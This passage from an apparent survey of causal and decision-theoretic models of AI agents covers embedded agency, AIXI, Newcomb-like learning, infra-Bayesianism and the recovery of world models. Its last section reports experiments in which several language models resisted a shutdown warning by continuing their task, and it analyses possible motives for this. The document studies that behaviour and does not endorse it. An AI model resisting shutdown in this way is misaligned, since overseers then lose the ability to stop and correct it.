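Conditioning does no harm if the actions and observations have no hidden common cause. If the model observed the prize's location before choosing, that observation would block the path from $A$ back through $\Theta$, and both updates would agree. The difference is also small when the observations reveal almost everything about the hidden cause. The right update also depends on the direction of the arrows, since certainty would be justified if opening a box caused the prize to appear in it.

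For a language model, the hidden cause may be what the writer of a text knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from text that includes its guess. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat its guess as fact.

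### Training a model on its own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals: factual teaching for observations and counterfactual teaching for actions. Factual teaching penalises the model for giving a low probability to what happened. In counterfactual teaching, the model predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to that action. Because the model's own actions go into its memory during training, it learns that they carry no information about the hidden cause.

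This method needs an expert available throughout training. Suppose the developers have only recordings, and the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had opened box 2. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place when that recording was made. More recordings would not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

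This analysis is out of date as a description of AI systems because it covers models that only imitate, and developers now routinely train assistants further on the assistants' own outputs. Douglas and colleagues argue that this further training reduces self-delusion, because the new data show how often the model's guesses are wrong.

One test of this used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions in the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so a model trained on their moves expected the lock to open after it had guessed the last five switches. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, measured by KL divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16% to 17%.

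Douglas and colleagues also describe predictor-policy incoherence, a related error about the agent's future actions. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners therefore start with a heart. If the developers ask the model to play as a winner would, it starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would have won every time it started with a diamond by choosing diamonds in the remaining rounds.

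Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy, provided the original players sometimes tried every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Both experiments used small models and simple games, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work.

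### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Reinforcement learning usually avoids self-delusion by leaving the agent out of its model of the world. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is the extreme case. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each action, it shifts weight towards the programs that best predicted what it observed. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward under these weights. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard for ideal learning.

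In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. AIXI's actions are inputs to its environment programs, and the programs don't predict them. Only observations change the programs' weights, as in Ortega and colleagues' rule for interventions.

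A real agent runs on hardware inside the world, possibly alongside similar agents. AIXI can't represent a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any program it considers. In such a world, AIXI's predictions may never become accurate.

The obvious repair is to use one distribution for the whole sequence of actions and observations, which gives an agent Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. Programs then gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well, so each action becomes evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the right prediction, even in a world that only repeats each action back to the agent. Ordinary AIXI would learn to predict this world.

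This is a worst-case result. No program could generate such a sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI itself would ever produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one at each step lets the predictor learn any deterministic world, whatever the agent does. They doubt this extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

### One model of the agent and its world

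*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach into a theory of agents that learn about themselves. Each hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$, which describes the agent together with everything around it. Averaging over universes gives two predictors, where $h$ is the history so far:

- the self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, predicts what the agent will do next
- the environment model, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, predicts what it will observe if it does $a$.

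After taking action $a$ and observing $e$, the agent multiplies the weight of each universe by $\lambda(a \mid h)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a)$ and rescales the weights so they sum to one. AIXI would use only the second factor. The first factor is the same kind that deluded the imitator, but here it can describe how this agent acts rather than how an expert acts.

That makes the update reliable in the long run if the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true universe, including a correct description of the agent itself. This condition is called a grain of truth. Suppose the model in the prize example initially assigns a 90% probability to whoever chooses the boxes being an expert, and 10% to the chooser guessing. On its first pick, it expects the prize with probability 0.95. The first frog rules out the expert, and from then on the model assigns the prize the correct probability of 0.5.

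The condition is hard to satisfy in general because the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding its current policy to the list of hypotheses changes those beliefs, which may change the policy, which then has to be added too. The paper's solution is a predictor that programs inside the universes can also consult, built so that its answers stay consistent when they do. The resulting agents can't run on any computer, and they must all share the same predictor.

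To choose an action, the agent conditions on each option in turn, as EDT recommends, so it must give every option nonzero probability. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows its own source code and everything that follows from it already knows what it will do. Such an agent would give its other options zero probability. The embedded agents avoid this problem by being uncertain which program they are.

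### How self-knowledge leads to cooperation

An agent can use its beliefs about itself to learn about other agents that are similar to it. AI systems may be similar because they come from the same base model or have found similar solutions to similar tasks. Under the theory, an agent can then reason that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations.

Suppose two agents play one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One agent thinks the other is 80% likely to make the same choice as it does, but has no idea in advance which choice that will be. In the table, this agent either uses its own action as evidence about the other's choice or ignores that evidence.

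| Agent's choice | Uses its action as evidence | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ | $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ |
| Defect | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$ | $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$ |

The agent that uses the evidence cooperates, and would do so whenever it thought a match was more than 75% likely. The two agents move independently in every universe it considers, but its own cooperation is evidence that it lives in a universe where agents like it cooperate.

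The strength of this link depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The paper argues that a preference for simple hypotheses creates such a link, because a description of a universe where two agents run the same code has to include that code only once. It proves that the standard mathematical version of this preference always links the agent's policy to its environment. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the link may be too weak or concern something unrelated to cooperation.

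The paper proves that, in repeated games, agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does as well as it can given its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a subjective embedded equilibrium can involve cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma between copies.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a related method that runs on ordinary computers. The method trains a sequence model on actions and observations from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each possible action, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes the actions with better results more likely. The games it plays become training data for the next version of the model.

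### What each choice can miss

An agent that ignores the evidence its own actions provide misses real correlations. In the example above, two such agents both defect and get 1 each, while two that use the evidence get 2 each. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that, averaged over the universes an agent considers possible, linked beliefs predict at least as well as the same beliefs with the link removed. Linked beliefs can still predict worse in a particular universe, such as one where the other agent is quite different.

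An agent that treats its own actions as evidence about its world can get trapped in a bad habit. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point a day from its usual routine and could earn 5 from a new method. It considers two possible universes. In the good one, which it thinks is 95% likely, assistants like it keep to the routine 99% of the time. In the bad one, they switch 99% of the time and lose 10 points whatever they do. If the assistant treats switching as an intervention, it values the new method at 4.25 and the routine at 0.45, so it switches. If it instead conditions on switching, the probability of the bad universe rises to 84% and the value of the new method falls to −7.6, so it keeps to its routine. Each day of routine then makes it more confident that it is in the good universe.

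Agents that ignore the evidence can also get stuck if they start out convinced that any new action would be disastrous and so never try one. Linked beliefs add another way to get stuck. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs would make an embedded agent stick to that policy. Random exploration can make the agent try other actions, but it may also lead the agent to damage itself irreversibly.

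A model can also accurately predict what an agent will do and observe without covering actions the agent doesn't take. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a model can predict: observations given any actions, actions given any observations, or the combined sequence that actually occurs. In their example, the world contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, the other leaves it alone, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. If a reading is right 80% of the time, one reading of 1 makes the agent 80% sure that the bit is 1. Two such readings make it 94% sure, and three make it 98% sure. A full model of the environment needs a separate state for each level of confidence, so it needs infinitely many states.

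But if the agent never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, a model of what actually happens needs only finitely many states. That model will predict the agent's experience perfectly, but it won't predict what would happen if the agent left the bit alone 50 times. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model learned from an agent's behaviour may represent only the agent and environment as they currently interact. Someone who finds such a model inside an AI system can't assume that it will predict the effects of interventions.

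### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like environments

Many reinforcement learners have no model of themselves or the world. They keep a running estimate of the reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

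In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, the predictor fills that box with probability $p$. Taking one box then earns $10p$ on average, and taking both earns $10p + 5$. Averaged over both choices, the policy earns $5 + 5p$, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. But a learner that takes one box 90% of the time finds that one box earns 9 on average and both earn 14. It therefore takes both more often, $p$ falls, and it ends up earning 5 instead of 10.

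Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can only settle on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available while that policy is in force. In this problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

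The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each individual choice with 99% accuracy, as in the usual story, a reinforcement learner faces an ordinary learning problem. Taking one box earns far more on average, so the agent learns to do that.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does, so the best policy is to choose a city by tossing a coin. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't settle on that policy. Learners that choose more randomly and reduce the randomness slowly do settle in many such problems, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these learners almost certainly never settle.

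Self-driving cars may face this problem in practice. Suppose engineers test careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so they treat the cars the same every day, and careful driving looks good. Once the cars always drive carefully and people know it, other drivers cut in front of them more often. The trial missed this response because it measured the effect of careful driving as a single action, not as a known policy.

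Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid this failure and converge on the best policy they consider, but Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead uses worst-case planning. For testing, *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in situations that never occurred, such as after a history with no rewards.

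The behaviour of a trained agent can also depend on how its overseer calculates rewards. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer who judges each action by its expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to maximise the score and the overseer uses another to calculate it, and either may determine what the agent does. For example, suppose that in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and calculates expected utility conditional on that choice. Taking one box then gets the higher score, so even an agent that follows CDT will take one box.

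## Alternatives to physical causal graphs

The standard causal graph suits the file-clearing assistant because the modeller knows which variables matter, can test each arrow by experiment, and can assign probabilities to everything else. With mechanism variables, the graph can also represent a predictor that reacts to the agent's decision rule. A modeller has reason to consider an alternative when a definition needs facts that no experiment could supply, when two systems match only because they compute the same thing, when nobody knows which variables to include, or when nothing justifies a particular probability distribution.

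### Regimes instead of counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid treats causal inference as a way to help people make decisions. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he adds to the graph a regime indicator, which records how a variable gets its value. For the assistant's warnings, the indicator $R$ has three values: an engineer forces a warning, an engineer blocks it, or the assistant follows its usual policy. $R$ resembles the variable $I$ that Glymour and Meek add, but has no probability distribution because the decision-maker chooses its value.

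The causal claims are all about what stays the same across regimes. Here, the chance of a stop is the same in every regime given both the self-check result and whether there was a warning, written $S \perp R \mid (W, C)$. The simpler claim $S \perp R \mid W$, which leaves out the self-check result, is false because, without a warning, the user stops 7% of jobs under the usual policy and 12% when an engineer blocks warnings. With the self-check result included, a modeller can use ordinary records to predict what blocking would do. The records must also come from comparable cases. For example, someone with an unusually severe headache can't rely on data about ordinary headaches.

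This approach has no functions or exogenous variables, so it cannot express counterfactuals about a particular case. Dawid objects to such counterfactuals because no data could test them. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give the example of a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. Out of 100 patients, it might help 28 and harm nobody, or help 49 and harm 21 others who would have recovered without it. A trial of any size would look the same in both cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, makes the same point about structural equations, where the correlation between a patient's two possible outcomes can take any value without changing anything observable.

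Dawid and Senn argue that a doctor doesn't need to know this correlation. Treating all 100 patients produces 49 recoveries, and no other rule based on the same information does better. They call the proposal by Pearl and others to weigh individual benefit and harm "dangerously misguided". *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) accepts that individual counterfactuals require the extra assumption that each person's possible outcomes are fixed, but warns that averages can be misleading when making decisions about individuals. It suggests also considering the rate of harm.

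The disagreement is partly about values. Suppose each patient harmed counts as an additional loss of two recoveries. Treating 100 patients is then worth 28 recoveries if it harms nobody and $28 - 42 = -14$ if it harms 21. A doctor with these values needs to know how many patients the treatment harms, which the trial can't determine.

The same objection rules out some of the incentive definitions from earlier. The table follows from how Everitt and colleagues define them.

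| Definition | What it compares | Without counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The best average score with and without an observation | Kept |
| Value of control | The best average score with and without control of a variable | Kept |
| Response incentive | The decision in one case before and after a change, with the exogenous variables fixed | Lost |
| Instrumental control incentive | The actual score and a nested counterfactual | Lost |

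Counterfactual fairness is lost too. The three conditions for shutdown instructability survive, because they use only probabilities and averages under interventions.

Suppose half the students of each race attend the strong school. In one model, changing a student's race would never change their school, while in a second model it always would, as often from strong to weak as the reverse. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, since half of each group attends the strong school. But a grade predictor that uses the school responds to race only in the second model. Dawid would say that this difference has no empirical content.

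A modeller could replace the lost definitions with comparisons of averages. For the recommender, this means drawing the user's opinion from the distribution that neutral posts produce, then showing the polarising post. This gives 0.4 clicks, the same as the nested counterfactual. But such comparisons miss effects that cancel out, as in the second school model.

The objection is weaker for software. Dawid and Senn make an exception for fully deterministic systems that people completely understand. A developer can observe both outcomes of one case by rerunning a simulation with the same random seed, but cannot do this with a human user.

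Dawid also concedes that some questions seem to need counterfactuals, such as whether a product caused a particular person's illness. Because the approach assumes the decision-maker chooses freely, it can't settle whether an agent should treat its choice as an intervention. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) points out that an independence assumption in Dawid's proofs doesn't fit the framework, but shows that the conclusions still hold.

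### Arrows for logical dependence

Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to the same sum even if they have no common history. Yudkowsky and Soares use examples like this to argue that some dependence is logical rather than causal. This is why an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the output of its decision function, which is a node in its graph with arrows to everything that computes or predicts that output.

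A fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible output, so it is hard to say what would follow from a different one. The question is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Presumably every working calculator would show 7337, but it is unclear whether 6288 + 1049 would also go up by one. Ordinary logic doesn't determine the answer, because a contradiction implies every statement. An engineer can't find out by experiment either, as they could with a physical variable, because a sum can't be changed.

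The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*, shows how an agent can go wrong by relying on proofs about its own choice. The agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it knows its own code and how the world works. It searches for a proof of what it would get from each option, then takes the option with the higher proven payoff.

1. Suppose it first finds a proof that taking the \$5 bill yields \$5 and taking the \$10 bill yields nothing.
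2. It therefore takes the \$5 bill.
3. Both halves of the proven statement are then true. In logic, "if the agent takes the \$10 bill, it gets nothing" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't take the \$10 bill.

The proof contains no error, yet the agent has lost \$5 by trusting it. Such a proof can exist because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. An agent that can follow the three steps in advance can prove that the bad statement is true if it is provable, provided its search would reach a proof of that statement before the correct proof.

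A causal graph with an arrow from the choice to the money solves this simple version, because do(take the \$10 bill) yields \$10. But someone has to supply the graph, and a physical causal graph doesn't show which other programs' outputs should change along with the agent's.

Conditioning on an action doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between a \$1 bill and a \$100 bill. If the agent learned that it had taken the \$1 bill, it might infer that it had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying \$1,000 for \$1 bills, but that doesn't make taking the \$1 bill a good idea. They also consider an agent that imagines running a different decision function. This agent would still have to work out how predictors of its actual function would respond.

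FDT therefore takes the logical graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that discovering this graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. They are encouraged that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false. They also note that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because a mathematician who assumes something false is often trying to derive a contradiction, which an FDT agent has to avoid.

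### Deriving variables from a set of possibilities

The methods above start with variables already chosen. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts with a set of possibilities and treats every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. A factorization is a collection of these variables that work like coordinates, so that choosing one value for each picks out exactly one possibility. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

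Consider the set {00, 01, 10, 11}. Let $X$ be the first bit, $Y$ the second bit and $V$ whether the two bits match. Any two of these variables form a factorization, because they determine the third. (The set's only other factorization is a single variable with four values.) The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors needed to calculate it. If the factors are $X$ and $V$, the histories are

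$$h(X) = \{X\}, \qquad h(V) = \{V\}, \qquad h(Y) = \{X, V\}.$$

In Garrabrant's definition, one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, as with $X$ and $Y$ here. Variables whose histories don't overlap, such as $X$ and $V$, are independent in every probability distribution that fits the factored set.

Suppose the first bit, $X$, is a message and the second, $Y$, is what arrives over a noisy line. The message is 1 in 30% of cases, and the line delivers either bit correctly 80% of the time. The probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 are therefore 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. A graph that contains only $X$ and $Y$ fits these probabilities equally well with the arrow in either direction.

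The graph leaves out $V$, which records whether the sent bit $X$ and the received bit $Y$ match. They match 80% of the time whichever bit was sent, so $V$ is independent of $X$. But $V$ is not independent of $Y$, because the bits match for only 63% of the 1s received and 90% of the 0s. Garrabrant proves that when $X$ and $V$ are independent and $V$ isn't constant, $X$ comes strictly before $Y$ in every factored set that fits the distribution. A modeller could add $V$ to the graph, but would have to think of it first, and Pearl's standard methods for inferring arrows from observations work poorly when some variables are functions of others.

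Factored sets also show when a counterfactual is ambiguous. Suppose the factors are $X$ and $V$, and the bits are 00. The second bit could have been 1 because the line failed, giving 01, or because the message was different, giving 11. Changing the first bit is not ambiguous, because the modeller can hold $V$ fixed.

Garrabrant uses the same tools to define observation. An agent observes an event only if its choice can't affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, affects nothing the agent cares about. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent's choice affects whether the box is full, so by this definition the agent doesn't observe that the box is full, even when the money is in front of it.

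The method works only if independence in the data reflects real structure. If the message were equally likely to be 0 or 1, $V$ would be independent of each bit, and no factored set would fit. Garrabrant describes the related case of four equally likely possibilities as a major obstacle. The number of factorizations also grows quickly, from 4 for a set of four possibilities to 1,681 for eight and about $4 \times 10^{21}$ for 24. In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether any procedure could always determine if one variable must come before another, and the main results covered only finite sets.

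### Planning for the worst distribution in a set

An agent may have no good basis for assigning probabilities, for example when an opponent controls the conditions. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, represents it with a set of candidate distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\,\in\,\Psi(\pi)} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big).$$

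Here $f$ is the total reward, and $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set of candidates if the agent follows policy $\pi$. Each candidate consists of a distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. If the weights start at 1 and the offsets at 0, the rule compares policies by their lowest expected reward. With a single candidate, it is the same as ordinary Bayesian planning.

The offsets matter once the agent makes an observation. A Bayesian agent discards the possibilities that the observation rules out, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds their probability-weighted reward to the offset. If these possibilities had a total probability of 0.5 and an average reward of 4, the offset rises by 2. The agent then rescales the candidates. Keeping the value of the ruled-out possibilities makes the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it made before the observation.

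Because the set depends on the policy, the environment can respond to that policy without an arrow showing how. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests this on a version of Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box and \$10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$ and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, the predictor fills that box with probability $q = (2\alpha - 1)p + 1 - \alpha$. The average reward is $10q + 1 - p$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, which is where the agent switched in the test.

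This result provides little evidence about worst-case planning because the experimenters told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no Knightian uncertainty. An evidential decision theorist would make the same choices. The modeller still has to decide whether the prediction depends on the agent's policy, which is the hard part of drawing the graph.

A second test has two slot machine arms whose chances of paying out may change every round. The first arm's chance stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. At worst, it misses out on 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. The paper compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case, but acknowledges that a Bayesian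 agent that spread probability evenly over the ranges would also choose the second arm.

The most informative test adds a trap. One arm pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and those in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two kinds of world. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

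| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it because it might be trapped.

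Its protection also depends on which worlds the modeller includes in the set. An agent whose set contained only safe worlds would have walked into the trap. So far, the implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes, in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Approach | What it represents | What it assumes | What it cannot yet do |
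|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid's regimes | What stays the same when someone sets a variable | A free choice of action, and data from comparable cases | Express response and instrumental control incentives as defined, or identify the cause of a particular outcome |
| Functional decision theory | Systems that compute or predict the same function | A logical graph that somebody supplies | Say what would follow if a fixed program gave another output |
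| Finite factored sets | Order and dependence among all the variables definable on a set | A finite set, and independence that isn't a coincidence | Handle infinite sets or four equally likely possibilities |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Sets of distributions that may depend on the agent's policy | A set that includes the real dangers, and a preference for the best worst case | Run on large problems or avoid heavy losses in safe worlds |

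## Testing the models on trained AI systems

A causal diagram of a trained system is a hypothesis about what the system has learned and what it is trying to achieve. Good training scores do little to confirm it, because several diagrams can fit the same behaviour. A better test is to change something, such as the environment, task or reward, and see whether the system's choices change as the diagram implies.

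### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low regret, meaning it does nearly as well as the best policy, across a large enough set of interventions on that environment. If the agent has zero regret, the model is exact.

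The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. In the file-clearing example, suppose an agent scores 1 point for correctly guessing whether the log will show an error, and sees neither the plan nor the log. We tell it that with probability $p$ someone will put a fault in the plan, and that otherwise someone will wipe the log. A fault produces a logged error 60% of the time, so the chance of a logged error is $0.6p$. The best guess switches from "no error" to "error" when this chance passes one half, at $p = 5/6$. An experimenter who doesn't know how often a fault produces a logged error can calculate it from the point where the agent switches, as $0.5 \div (5/6) = 0.6$.

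The experimenter can use similar questions to find the arrow's direction. If the log caused the fault, putting a fault in the plan would leave the chance of an error at its usual 0.12. By varying the mixtures, the experimenter can recover every arrow and probability upstream of the utility, including those for variables the agent never observes.

An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. If its regret on each guess can be as high as 0.02 points, it may switch anywhere between $p = 0.82$ and $p = 0.85$, which puts the estimate between 0.59 and 0.61. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, though the weakest arrows may be impossible to detect. They also measured how accurately the method recovered the arrows and probabilities at different levels of regret, using 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and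 two hidden yes-or-no variables.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of them. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect anything else that matters to its utility. This holds for guessing and classification, but not for the file-clearing assistant, whose warnings influence the user. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. There are also rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, because it does not affect the agent's choices.

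Nobody can test an assistant against every possible intervention, so the theorem's contrapositive may be more useful: if an agent's choices imply a badly wrong causal model, some change to the environment will make it perform badly.

### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. A world model here gives the probability of each next state after each action. Suppose a robot presses a button that sometimes opens a door. We ask it to aim for either at most 60 door openings in the next 100 presses or more than 60. A capable robot picks the likelier goal. If we raise the threshold from 60 and the robot's choice switches at about 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

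If the agent can achieve goals with up to $n$ steps at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and 0.03 when $n$ is 501. But an agent that cares only about the next step can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

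The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent fully observes it, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the average error in the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, randomness and less general agents.

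An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new environments. If two variables change together at every step, an agent can plan for any goal by predicting both, without knowing which affects the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone intervenes on one of them. A system that handles many tasks in a familiar setting may therefore lack the causal knowledge to cope when the setting changes.

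Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but they do not show whether the agent uses the model to plan or which objective it pursues.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

Shutdown experiments test the objective more directly. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

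Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. Thorstad also reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models still complied when told that a more capable system would replace them.

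Thorstad argues that these results provide little evidence about catastrophes, since the experiment used a single harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results also don't show why the models resisted.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

A system that carries on after a stop request may value staying on, may care more about finishing its task, or may have misread the instruction. To compare these explanations, suppose the system carries on whenever

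$$t(1-q) + v - c > 0.$$

Here $t$ is the weight the system gives to finishing the task, $q$ is the chance that the task gets finished even if the system stops, $v$ is the weight it gives to staying on, and $c$ is the weight it gives to the stop instruction, as the system understands that instruction. The table gives the value of this expression for three imaginary systems, starting with $q = 0$. Handing the task to another system raises $q$ to 1, pausing the system instead of deleting it lowers $v$ to 0, and clarifying the instruction sets $c$ to 2.

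| Explanation | $t$ | $v$ | $c$ | At first | Task handed over | Pause, not deletion | Clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values staying on | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Puts the task first | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Misread the instruction | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

All three systems carry on at first. Handing over the task stops the two that don't value staying on, and clarifying the instruction then distinguishes those two. But a very forceful instruction could raise $c$ to 4 and stop all three. The fall in Grok 4's rate from 67% to 2% therefore doesn't show that it had misunderstood the milder wording.

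The DeepMind team also ran a handover-like test, asking the models to stop only after they had finished the task. All three complied every time. This result is more consistent with the models prioritizing the task or misreading an instruction than with a strong preference for staying on.

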